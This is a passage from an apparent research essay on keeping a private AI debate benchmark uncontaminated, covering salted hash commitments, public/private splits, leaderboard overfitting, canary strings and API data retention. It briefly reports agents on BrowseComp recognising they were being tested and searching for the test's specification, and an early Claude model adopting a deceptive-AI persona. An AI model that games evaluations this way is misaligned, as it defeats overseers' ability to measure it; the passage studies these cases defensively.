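Maintainers can combine these measures, for example by adding a licence to a gated download. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a "no derivatives" licence to discourage people from sharing unencrypted copies. They acknowledge that decrypting a file may not legally count as making a derivative, and intend the licence mainly as guidance for people who want to cooperate. Their whole approach assumes that developers value clean tests and won't try to cheat.

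A published password also offers little protection if a model recognises a public test while taking it and looks for the answers. Such a search is an example of what Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination.

Many tests outside debate make their questions public and keep only the answers secret. Jacovi and colleagues criticise this because developers can still collect the questions and have somebody answer them. This approach isn't possible in debate because there is no answer key to hide. Anyone who has the motion can prepare a case for each side.

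Scoring by the maintainer alone protects motions best, but it is expensive and researchers may avoid it. Jacovi and colleagues checked five leaderboards with hidden answers and found that, for an average of 4.2 models per leaderboard, researchers had cited the dataset but used its development data instead of submitting results. Debate researchers would probably do the same with a public sample, so maintainers should clearly mark which results come from the private motions.

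### Proving that a private set has not changed

A maintainer who keeps motions private could quietly replace the ones a sponsor's model lost on. Publishing a hash of the motions in advance makes such a swap detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 always turns the same text into the same fixed-length string, and changing even a comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

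But a hash doesn't necessarily hide a short text. Suppose a motion has the form "This house would ban zoos in France". With 200 verbs, 20,000 things and 10,000 places, there are 40 billion possible motions. A fast graphics card can hash more than ten billion short texts a second, so an outsider could try them all in about four seconds and find the match. Most motions would be harder to guess, because they are less regular and a guess has to match every character, but a topic label or a leaked draft would narrow the search considerably.

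The remedy is a salt, a long random string that the maintainer adds to the motion before hashing it. An outsider would then have to guess both, and a salt of 32 random bytes has too many possible values to try. The salt must be secret, unlike the salts that websites use when storing hashed passwords, which need not be. With the salt, the hash works as a cryptographic commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which discusses commitments to private AI models, gives two requirements for a commitment. The published string must reveal nothing about the message, and nobody should be able to open it later as a different message.

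For a set of motions, the procedure would be:

1. Fix the exact text of each motion and its information sheet.
2. Generate a different secret salt for each motion.
3. Hash each salt together with its text, and publish the list of hashes before scoring any model.
4. When a motion retires, publish its text and salt so that anyone can recompute the hash.

Each motion needs its own salt because retiring a motion reveals its salt. If all the motions shared one salt, outsiders could then go back to guessing the others.

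Morla and colleagues publish a manifest for the private half of AgentFairBench, the test of unequal treatment by AI agents. The manifest gives the number of items, their mix of subjects and difficulty, the rules for constructing them, a shortened SHA-256 hash for each item and a hash of the whole file. They argue that an outsider can confirm, without seeing an item, that the set existed before scoring, has the stated composition and hasn't changed since.

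This is a little too strong. Outsiders can't tell from a hash whether an unseen item is about hiring or lending, so they have to trust the stated composition until somebody opens the file. They also can't tell which file the maintainers used for scoring. But the hashes make it possible to expose a false account later, and an auditor who sees the file can use them to check the account now.

Debate maintainers who copy the scheme should use salts and publish a full-length hash of the whole file. If they kept only 16 of the hash's 64 characters, a dishonest maintainer could find two motions with the same shortened hash after about five billion attempts, publish that hash and choose between the motions later.

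A maintainer who publishes a hash of the motions could still score selectively, for example by committing to 200 motions and reporting results only on the 120 that suited a favoured model. To prevent this, the published commitment should also cover the judges, their instructions and the list of debates to run. *MedPhysBench* publishes a hash of its items, as well as hashes of the software packages that fix the items' wording and the grader.

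*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to help outsiders verify the scores that AI companies report. For a debate test, the main benefit would be a date that the maintainer can't alter. Posting the hashes to several independent web archives would probably work nearly as well.

### Can outsiders trust results they cannot reproduce?

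Keeping motions private conflicts with ordinary scientific practice. If only the maintainers have the motions, nobody else can rerun the debates or notice that a motion is badly worded or that most of the motions assume an American view of politics. Publishing a hash of the motions doesn't solve these problems, because a hash can only show that the motions haven't changed.

A common compromise is to publish half of the set. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models' answers stick to a supplied document, used balanced random sampling to split its examples into a public set of 860 and a private set of 859. Outsiders can study the public examples and run their own models on them, while the private ones protect the leaderboard.

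The public half is evidence about bias in the private half only if the maintainers didn't choose which motions to release. They could prove this by publishing salted hashes of all 200 motions and letting a later lottery draw decide which 100 to make public. If five of the 200 were badly biased, the draw would leave all five in the private half only about 3% of the time. An outsider who found no badly biased motions in the public half could therefore be fairly confident that the private half had few.

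Comparing scores on the public and private halves can also reveal contamination, although researchers disagree about how much to infer from a gap. *NitiBench+* states that a model which scores far higher on the released questions than on the private ones has seen the released questions. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models did better on the public tasks, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, but the paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of memorisation. This caution seems right, since one half may be easier for some models. On *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, public and private scores for 47 model configurations had a correlation of about 0.97, so publishing part of a test need not distort the ranking straight away. A debate test with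 only 100 motions in each half would detect only large gaps.

Outside auditors can inspect the motions that stay private. A maintainer might ask experienced debate judges from several countries to read the whole set in confidence, check it against the hashes and publish their criticisms. Morla and colleagues had one practitioner in each field review the AgentFairBench profiles, and the practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 difficulty labels. Auditors make a private test more credible, but each one could also leak it.

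Publishing motions after a test lets anyone check the results. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam with public rules and secret tasks, in which developers commit to a fixed version of their model before the organisers reveal the tasks. The organisers would publish the tasks and scoring software afterwards. In debate, outsiders may be unable to rerun the matchups by then because companies withdraw old models, but they can give the published transcripts to new judges. Until publication, they have to rely on the maintainers and auditors.

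### FrontierMath and who holds the private set

People also need to know who has access to a private set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test by the research organisation Epoch AI, and then announced a high score on it for its model o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems.

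According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI acknowledges that many contributors did not know about the arrangement.

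In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI defended the arrangement by citing a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material and a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. In its own clarification, Epoch AI said that a 50-problem holdout set was still unfinished and that OpenAI would receive those problems but not their solutions.

Outsiders had to rely on an unwritten promise by OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, and for a time they didn't know they were relying on it. OpenAI's competitors also didn't have the same access. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

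The holdout arrangement would work much worse for debate than for mathematics. A developer without the solution to a hard mathematics problem still has to solve it, but it can generate hundreds of speeches on any motion it has and train on the best. A company that funds a debate test should therefore not receive any of the private motions. The maintainers should publish the funding terms and a list of organisations with access before anyone contributes motions.

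### How scores leak information

Developers can learn about the private set from repeated scores, even if no one outside the test ever sees a motion. If a developer submits ten identical copies of a model whose true win rate is 50%, and each copy has 100 independent debates, the best copy will win about 58% on average by chance alone. With 27 copies, the best will win about 60%. If the developer reports only the best result, the model looks stronger than it is.

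Developers can gain more by using each score to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each example 10,000 meaningless attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They picked attributes that happened to match the labels in both the training data and a separate holdout set of 10,000 examples. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored more than 63% on the holdout set, which was no longer an independent test because they had used it to choose the attributes.

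In a debate test, a developer might try dozens of small changes, such as opening with a historical example or conceding weak points early, and keep each change that raised the private win rate. Some would be real improvements, but others would only suit those 200 motions and their judges, or raise the win rate by chance. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes the same problem in one entry to an image-analysis competition. Changes that improved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to improve the private score too, while smaller ones often didn't.

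Maintainers can limit the number of submissions or reveal less after each one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes releasing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of five points and a previous best of 55%, a result of 58% would leave the displayed score at 55%, while 61% would raise it to 60% after rounding. The developer therefore learns almost nothing from small chance gains. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the potential error by ten under the usual method, but raises the Ladder's worst-case error bound by only about 44%.

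The mathematical guarantee is weak for a test as small as 200 motions, and it holds only if a score depends on the submission alone. Bradley–Terry ratings also change when new opponents join, so a debate tester would have to use a fixed group of opponents. The basic rule still seems useful. Another option, from Dwork and colleagues, is to tell developers only whether their holdout result is close to their training result, and to give a deliberately noisy figure if it isn't. A debate tester could similarly confirm that a model's private win rate was within five points of its rate on the public sample.

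The best-known dispute about repeated testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions there and could choose to publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. As an experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

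LMArena, which ran the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped and that any provider could test several versions. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because choosing the highest of several scores that differ only by chance inflates the result. LMArena's argument about new votes is stronger, at least for its own site, because users keep bringing new questions and their votes correct a lucky early score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows providers to test several private versions, but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes.

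A private motion set gets no such correction, since rerunning the chosen version on the same 200 motions would remove some of the luck but not the advantage of having tuned the model to those motions. The maintainers would need to score the released version on reserve motions that no earlier version had debated. They could also adopt two of Singh and colleagues' recommendations by publishing the score of every version tested and limiting each company to testing, for instance, three versions at once.

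Arena also shares conversations from these private tests with the companies. A debate test that did the same would reveal its motions. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena conversations in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from its own site because it uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a model as judge. But many debate tests also use a fixed set of motions and model judges.

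## Canary strings

A canary string is a long, random string that a tester puts in every file of a test. Developers can then remove any document that contains the string before training, and testers can check afterwards whether a model reproduces it, which the model could hardly do by guessing. Both uses fail if people copy the test material without the string, as they often will with debate motions.

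### From privacy research to BIG-bench

Canaries began as a way to measure memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to know whether models trained on private text, such as emails, would memorise the secrets in it. They inserted random sequences into training data, including "The random number is 281265017", then compared the probability the model gave this sentence with the probability it gave the same sentence with other numbers. The inserted number was the most probable, by a factor of about 15 over the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

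They measured memorisation with a quantity they called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the inserted string)

There are a billion nine-digit strings, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30. A string the model has never seen would typically rank near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1. The researchers could extract a canary from one model after inserting it only nine times in the training data. A second model, with nearly the same accuracy but different training settings, memorised canaries quite differently.

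BIG-bench, a large collection released in 2022 of tasks for language models, turned the canary into a label for test files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that each task contains an identifier of random hexadecimal characters, which lets testers detect models trained on the tasks. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online post, adds that developers were meant to filter out any document containing the string.

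Many later tests included the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so that a filter for the original would remove their files too. *SGAnalog* (2026), a test of circuit design, puts the string in every circuit file it releases, as a comment that the circuit software ignores. Sharing a string makes filtering easier but detection less informative, because a model that reproduces the BIG-bench string could have learned it from any of these tests or from a blog post about them.

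### Which models reproduce the string

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that testers have found the BIG-bench string in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It describes the last case as puzzling, because Anthropic's public statements often imply that the company filters by canary strings.

There is also direct evidence that GPT-4's training data was contaminated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that portions of BIG-bench got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its reported results. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test of the base model on 19 tasks, in which the model recalled large portions of the code for four, including one on simple arithmetic. So although the model had certainly trained on some BIG-bench files, its ability to reproduce the canary string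 was a poor guide to which tasks it could recite.

### Filtering by string or by content

Gemini 3 Pro's case has a simpler explanation. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company does not filter Gemini's training data by canary string. It looks for the text of benchmark questions instead.

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that this approach is weaker than searching for the string, because it could miss three kinds of document: benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude, blog posts that show a model's reasoning on benchmark problems, and discussions of a particular question, such as bird experts debating the answer to one about hummingbirds. Developers could easily find and remove any of these that contained the string.

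Orr replied that Google's method is stronger. It should catch both the blog posts and the hummingbird discussion, whether or not anyone included the string, because they contain the question. He added that he would use both methods if it were up to him, and that he was speaking only about Gemini.

This answers the objection about discussions well, since people who discuss a question rarely paste in a canary string. It does not answer the objection about benchmarks missing from Google's list. Other developers' accounts suggest that this gap can be large:

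- *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing matches only for benchmarks in the developers' own test suite. The first version of the filter also failed on two reading tests because of how it processed their format.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, describes checking the data for the later stages of training against 30 benchmarks. Similarity measures picked out possible matches and a language model checked each one, because string matching misses paraphrases and translations. The developers removed 20,671 samples.
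- *K2-Horizon* (2026), from November, describes scanning all the training data against 208 benchmarks. The developers then removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which they reported results, which still came to more than 88,000 documents.

A new debate test from a small research group probably won't be on any of these lists, and in the K2-Horizon case even being on the list of 208 was not enough.

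Developers can't filter out private motions by content unless the maintainers share the text with them. A canary string avoids this, because the maintainers can tell every developer which string to look for without revealing the motions.

Filtering by content suits published motions better, but a developer has to decide how broadly to match. A filter that caught every rewording of "Schools should ban smartphones during the school day by default" would also remove ordinary newspaper articles about phones in schools. Few developers would accept that, and a narrower filter would leave most of the stock arguments in the training data. Arithmetic problems are easier to filter because a long question about a particular number of apples rarely appears outside copies of the test.

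### Searching a model's output for the string

Morla and colleagues give an unusually full account of detection for AgentFairBench. Its token has 28 characters, consisting of the benchmark's name, the word "canary", two hyphens and six characters that look random. Software searches every piece of text in a submitted set of results. It first looks for the exact token, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. It then moves a 28-character window along the text and calculates how close each stretch comes:

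similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer string)

The software flags a submission if any part of it has a similarity to the token of at least 0.85. The similarity is 0.857 after four edits and 0.821 after five, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The software will therefore catch a model that reproduces the token with up to four edits.

To estimate the rate of false alarms, Morla and colleagues ran the software on 528 pieces of text that models wrote from prompts without the token. It flagged none of them. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or about six false alarms in a submission with a thousand pieces of text. But the highest similarity among the 528 was only 0.308, so the rate for ordinary text is probably far lower.

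Guessing is a bigger problem. Morla and colleagues calculate that the token would appear at a given position in random text with a probability of about 2 in 10³⁴, though they put more trust in the measured rate. The calculation treats all 28 characters as random, but anyone who knows the benchmark's name and the usual format could write the first 22. A model that did so would need to get only two of the last six characters right, because the software allows four mistakes. If those six are hexadecimal digits, a random guess would succeed about one time in 20. The control texts can't reveal this weakness because they came from tasks such as writing job applicants' profiles, not from asking a model for the token.

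A debate tester can avoid the problem by using 32 random hexadecimal characters and comparing only those. A lucky guess would then be practically impossible, even with four mistakes allowed.

The 528 texts also don't show how often the software misses cases. To measure that, a tester would have to train a model on files containing the token and see how often the software caught it.

Searching a model's output for the string will miss a model that has learned it only weakly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of memorisation when developers train an existing model further, also compares the probability of the true code with that of alternatives. This can detect slight increases in the code's probability even when the model never writes it out. A debate tester could generate 1,024 strings, publish one with the motions and keep the rest secret. If an open model ranked the published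 string fourth most probable, the string's exposure would be log₂ 1,024 − log₂ 4 = 10 − 2 = 8. A model that had not been trained on the string would have a 1 in 256 chance of ranking it that high. This method works mainly for open models because it needs the model's probabilities.

Either method requires somebody to run the check. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a private coding test whose files contain canaries, but the researchers did not check whether the models in their study could reproduce the canaries. These may still help developers filter the files, but they have not yet provided any evidence about contamination.

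### Separate strings for public and private files

Morla and colleagues publish AgentFairBench's token in its public repository and attach the same token to every item in the private half. They argue that a model that reproduces the token may have trained only on the repository. But if the model's developers never had access to the repository, the private half must have leaked.

Anyone can access a public repository, including crawlers. A developer could rarely prove that its training data contained no copy of the repository and no page quoting the token. Reproduction of the shared token would therefore nearly always have an innocent explanation, so the token could hardly ever reveal a leak of the private items.

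A debate tester could put one canary string in the public sample and a different, unpublished one in the private file. If a model reproduced the unpublished string, at least some text from the private file must have reached the training data. The tester could also give each auditor a copy with its own string. If a model reproduced the string from one auditor's copy, the tester would know to start by questioning that auditor.

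However, developers can't filter for a string they don't know. Private files should therefore also contain a well-known string, such as the BIG-bench one, so that developers who filter for it will remove the files if they leak.

### What a result shows

This example uses invented figures to show how much the choice of string matters. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model trained on the motion file, and that such a model would reproduce the string 60% of the time. A model that had not trained on the file would reproduce a public string 20% of the time, because it had seen the string on other pages, but an unpublished string only 1% of the time.

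| Chance that the model trained on the file | Public string | Unpublished string |
|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 30% | 30% |
| If the model reproduces the string | 56% | 96% |
| If it does not | 18% | 15% |

Reproducing a public string is therefore only moderate evidence of exposure to the motions. The evidence is even weaker for Gemini 3 Pro because Google doesn't filter by the string, so the model could have learned it from discussion pages even if Google had removed every BIG-bench task. A model that can search the web might also look the string up, and Morla and colleagues point out that somebody may have pasted the repository into the prompt.

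The unpublished string gives much stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the model has memorised any particular motion. The tester can check that with the continuation test.

A model that can't reproduce either string is less likely to have trained on the motions, but it still may have. The string may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it, the developer may have trained the model not to recite such strings, or the model may have learned the motions from a copy without the string. For this reason, Morla and colleagues call their canary "a tripwire, not a contamination test".

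Angulo and colleagues argue more generally that questioning a closed model can't verify that a test is absent from its training data. They propose a form for reporting contamination alongside a score. The form accepts "unknown", which is the honest answer for most commercial models when the test is a published list of motions.

### Motions travel without their strings

BIG-bench tasks are files of questions and code, and someone who copies a whole file will usually copy the canary string with it. A motion is a single sentence, which people repeat in posts about the tournament, video titles and school club practice without including the string's 32 random characters. Putting the string beside every motion, instead of once at the top of the file, would help when software splits the file into pieces, but not when a person quotes only the motion.

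A canary string cannot protect familiar motions, because they are already public. If a tester adds one to a file of World Universities Debating Championship motions, a developer can filter out that file, but the original archive, the recordings and years of commentary will remain. *SGAnalog*, which uses circuits taken from public repositories, acknowledges that its canary cannot protect sources that were already public. Altered motions are only slightly better protected, because the string covers only the new wording and any information sheet.

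Canary strings are more useful on transcripts, which contain the arguments and which people tend to copy in larger pieces. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in Willison's *System Card*, an early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because it had trained on the published transcripts. Anthropic then began adding canary strings to the transcripts it released. A debate tester should include a string from the first day of publication, since copies made before it is added will never have it.

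For invented cases, a tester can also put a canary in the facts. The information sheet on Ostrel might give the spring's yield as 903,417 litres a day instead of 900,000, which makes no real difference to the arguments. A speaker who quotes the sheet will often quote the figure, so it can spread to places a random string would not. If a model later gives exactly 903,417 litres when asked about Ostrel's spring, it has almost certainly learned from the sheet or from a debate about it. The figure helps only with detection, because developers won't know to filter for it.

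### Putting the string in the prompt

A tester could also include the string in the prompt that gives a model its motion. If the provider keeps the prompt, it could then use the string to filter the prompt out of any later training data. This helps only if the provider checks customers' prompts for the string, and given Orr's account of Gemini, a tester shouldn't assume that Google does.

One disadvantage is that the string reveals to the model that it is being tested. This probably matters less in debate than in a test of whether a model behaves honestly when it thinks nobody is watching, because a prompt that assigns a side and describes a judge already looks like a test. A more serious concern is that a string containing the benchmark's name may lead the model to recall that benchmark's published debates.

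Web search makes this worse. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens (short pieces of text), the agents began to recognise that they were being tested and searched for the test's specification. A canary in the prompt would let a debating model recognise the test immediately and give it an ideal search term.

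Including the canary string in the prompt also makes memorisation harder to detect. If the model writes out the string, the tester can't tell whether it remembered the string or copied it. The tester would have to check for memorisation in a separate conversation.

Testers should probably leave the canary string out of scored debates unless the model provider confirms that it uses the string to filter prompts. In that case, they can use a random string that doesn't name the benchmark, give it to both debaters and remove it from the transcript before the judge reads it. Running some debates with and without the string would show whether it changes the results, although detecting a small effect would take hundreds of debates.

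Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend hiding random values in places where an honest agent has no reason to look. In a debate where models can open files, a tester could put one value in the judge's private instructions and another in the opponent's notes. If either value appeared in a debater's speech or its logged tool outputs, the tester would know which file the debater had read and could discard the debate.

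## Sending private motions through commercial model APIs

To have a commercial model debate a private motion, the maintainers must send the motion from their encrypted store through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its reply. Every company that handles the prompt could keep a copy. The leading providers promise not to train on what paying API customers send, unless the customer agrees, but outsiders can rarely check whether they keep that promise. Maintainers can reduce how much they send and how many companies receive it, but they can't test most leading models without sending something.

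### The path of a prompt

Suppose the maintainers want two commercial models to debate the motion about closing streets to cars. For each model, their program combines the motion, the assigned side and the instructions into a prompt, and usually saves a copy in its own log. It then sends the prompt either straight to the provider or to a routing service, which gives access to many providers through one account. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen used a routing service, OpenRouter, to reach ten models for $13 in total. Encryption protects the prompt from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider and any routing service receive the text in readable form.

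The provider's computers run the model and return the reply. They may also keep the prompt in a temporary cache that speeds up similar requests, a stored conversation that the customer can resume, and a log that the provider checks for misuse. Safety software scans the prompt and may refer it to an employee. If the model searches the web, the search company also receives part of the debate. Months later, the developer could add stored prompts to a new model's training data.

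Four different things can therefore happen to a motion after it reaches a company:

- The company stores it.
- Somebody at the company reads it.
- The company trains a model on it.
- The company discloses it to somebody else, such as a court or a business partner.

A company can promise never to train on a motion and still store it for a month, with the right to read it. Only training puts the motion directly into a later model, but an employee who read it could write practice motions like it, and anyone who received it could publish it where any developer's crawler could collect it.

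### Counting the calls

A side-swapped matchup consists of two ten-turn debates, so generating the speeches takes 20 calls. Three judges for each debate add six more, and all 26 calls include the motion. The calls go to as many as five companies, two for the debaters and three for the judges, as well as any routing service.

A tournament of 35 models has 595 possible pairings. If every pair debates the same motion, the calls add up quickly:

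| Calls carrying the motion | One matchup | All 595 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 20 | 11,900 |
| Verdicts | 6 | 3,570 |
| Total | 26 | 15,470 |

Each model gives 340 of these speeches, five in each of its 68 debates. The maintainers could avoid most of the calls by having each model face only six opponents, which takes 105 pairings and 2,730 calls. However, every debater's provider would still receive the motion and could store it.

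If a company did train on its logs, making fewer calls could make a model less likely to memorise a motion, because models memorise repeated text more easily, as the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues showed. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, but that might not remove 340 prompts containing the same motion, because most of the text around it would differ.

### Why transcripts reveal more than the motion

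A developer that has only the motion still has to work out the arguments, but a transcript contains ten speeches of arguments, including each side's answers to the other's best points.

The debaters' providers receive much of this too, because each prompt for a speech includes the debate so far. If the defending side always speaks first, the attacking model's provider receives the first nine speeches and generates the tenth. After the models swap sides and debate again, each provider has one complete debate and another that lacks only the final speech.

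A debater's provider receives only its own model's 68 debates on a motion, but if the same three judges decide every debate, each judge's provider receives all 1,190, with speeches by all 35 models. It also has its own model's verdict on each debate, usually with reasons. A developer could train a model on this collection to prefer the arguments that won, and a judge's provider may well have a model in the tournament. If maintainers can protect only some of their API calls, they should protect the calls to judges first.

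### What the providers promise

As of late 2026, three large providers promise that, by default, they will not train on prompts sent through their paid APIs. OpenAI has promised this since 1 March 2023. Anthropic makes the same promise for its commercial products in *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google makes it for paid use of Gemini in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March 2026.

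The companies still store prompts for a time, mainly to detect misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies* give the usual storage periods. Some customers can get zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts and replies after answering. Companies that resell access to models have their own rules, as Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains.

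| Service | Usual storage of prompts | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | By approval |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | By approval, but not normally for Claude Fable or Mythos |
| Gemini API | 55 days | By approval for each project |
| OpenAI's flagship models through Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | By separate approval |
| Claude Fable and Mythos through Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | May not be available |

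Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models, but the Anthropic document behind the table describes deletion within 30 days by default. Maintainers should plan for retention of up to 30 days.

The exceptions are the models a debate ranking most needs to include. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, released to the public in November 2026, among the models whose prompts the company keeps for at least 30 days. Some customers can temporarily get zero data retention for Fable, but only for internal business applications, and a public ranking might not qualify. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled cases, such as after a safety flag, and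 a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

### Free accounts, chat apps and feedback buttons

Google uses prompts and replies from the unpaid Gemini API and the unpaid version of AI Studio, its website for trying out models, to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Human reviewers may read them after Google has disconnected them from the customer's account. For users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies the data terms of its paid services even to unpaid use.

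An API call counts as paid only if its project has an active billing account. A tester in New York who created a project for a quick trial and forgot to set up billing could send all 200 private motions under terms that allow Google to use them.

Chat apps carry similar risks. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on chats if the user allows it, and may use chats flagged for safety review to train its safety models. It doesn't use "incognito" chats to improve Claude. Someone who pastes a private motion into a personal account to check its grammar may not remember which setting they chose.

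Giving feedback can also remove the protection of a commercial account. If a customer clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google's AI Studio sometimes asks users which of two replies is better. If they vote, Google records the conversation's prompts and replies and uses the feedback to develop its products. Google also lets API customers build datasets from their logs, and it may train models on any dataset they choose to share, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*.

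A program that runs debates never clicks a button, so the risk arises mostly when people draft motions and run trial debates. The simplest rule is never to enter private motions in a chat window.

### When companies keep prompts for longer

The usual storage periods have exceptions for safety and for the law. If safety software flags a conversation as a breach of Anthropic's usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. It keeps the software's results even for customers with zero data retention. The street motion is unlikely to trigger a flag, but one about publishing research on dangerous viruses might. Maintainers can put motions on such subjects in the public sample, where a stored copy does no harm.

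The legal exception became important in May 2025, when a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers had brought against the company. It covered API requests unless they had zero data retention, as well as ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 and it returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep some of the logs it had already saved.

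A tester who sent private motions through an ordinary API account that summer would have expected OpenAI to delete them within about a month, but a court order in an unrelated lawsuit required OpenAI to keep them for longer. The order covered storage and possible disclosure in the lawsuit, and gave OpenAI no new right to train on the logs.

### Intermediaries have terms of their own

A tester's agreement with a model's developer may not apply when the tester uses the model through another company. Google Cloud sells access to OpenAI's models, and by default it keeps logs of prompts and replies for up to 30 days. It warns that zero data retention approval from OpenAI doesn't carry over to Google Cloud, and that telling the API not to store a response doesn't switch off these logs. The customer has to apply again through Google Cloud, and OpenAI has to approve the request.

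Maintainers may also struggle to find out who receives a stored prompt. Google Cloud requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its platform to let it share the stored data with Anthropic, but Anthropic states that this data stays with the cloud provider. The two statements may describe different arrangements, but testers should get written confirmation of who will receive the data before sending any private motions.

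Routing services such as OpenRouter make this harder still, because several companies may host the same open model and the service can choose between them. The maintainers need acceptable terms from the routing service and every host it might use. They can often restrict requests to named hosts, and should record which host handled each call. Going directly to each provider takes more work, but avoids sending all 15,470 prompts through one company.

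### What researchers sent to ChatGPT

Researchers have exposed test data to a provider on a large scale before. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) studied how much of it reached OpenAI during ChatGPT's first year. They found 255 papers published between late November 2022 and early October 2023 and judged 212 relevant. For each of these, they recorded the datasets used, the number of examples sent and the interface.

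Balloccu and colleagues counted only data sent through the ChatGPT website, because OpenAI's policy at the time of their review allowed it to train on those conversations but not on API inputs. They found that 90 papers, or 42% of the relevant ones, had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. More than half of the datasets had leaked almost completely.

Some of these cases closely resemble debate tests. Researchers exposed almost all of the test set for a well-known task in which a model decides whether a tweet supports or opposes a position. Others asked ChatGPT to grade answers and gave it the correct ones for comparison, which Balloccu and colleagues call the worst kind of leak. A debate has no correct answer to send, but the prompt for a judge model still contains far more useful material than the motion alone. Some researchers also sent unpublished datasets, so OpenAI may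 have been the only other organisation with a copy.

The 4.7 million figure measures exposure and does not show that OpenAI trained on any of the examples. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had sent the whole dataset if their paper didn't mention taking a sample, and they found no sign that anyone had opted out of training. However, they could not count unpublished experiments, and they left out API inputs from before March 2023, even though OpenAI's policy had allowed it to train on those inputs.

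Use of the ChatGPT website fell quickly after OpenAI released the ChatGPT API in March 2023, but some researchers kept using it until September, often because it was free. Much of the exposure was therefore avoidable, and free accounts are still tempting today for the same reason.

### Promises and observed behaviour

Providers probably keep their promise not to train on API inputs in most cases. A provider that secretly broke it would risk lawsuits and losing its business customers, and a few thousand debate prompts would be a poor reason to take that risk. But this is only an inference from incentives, and it doesn't rule out mistakes, such as an engineer copying the wrong log into a training set.

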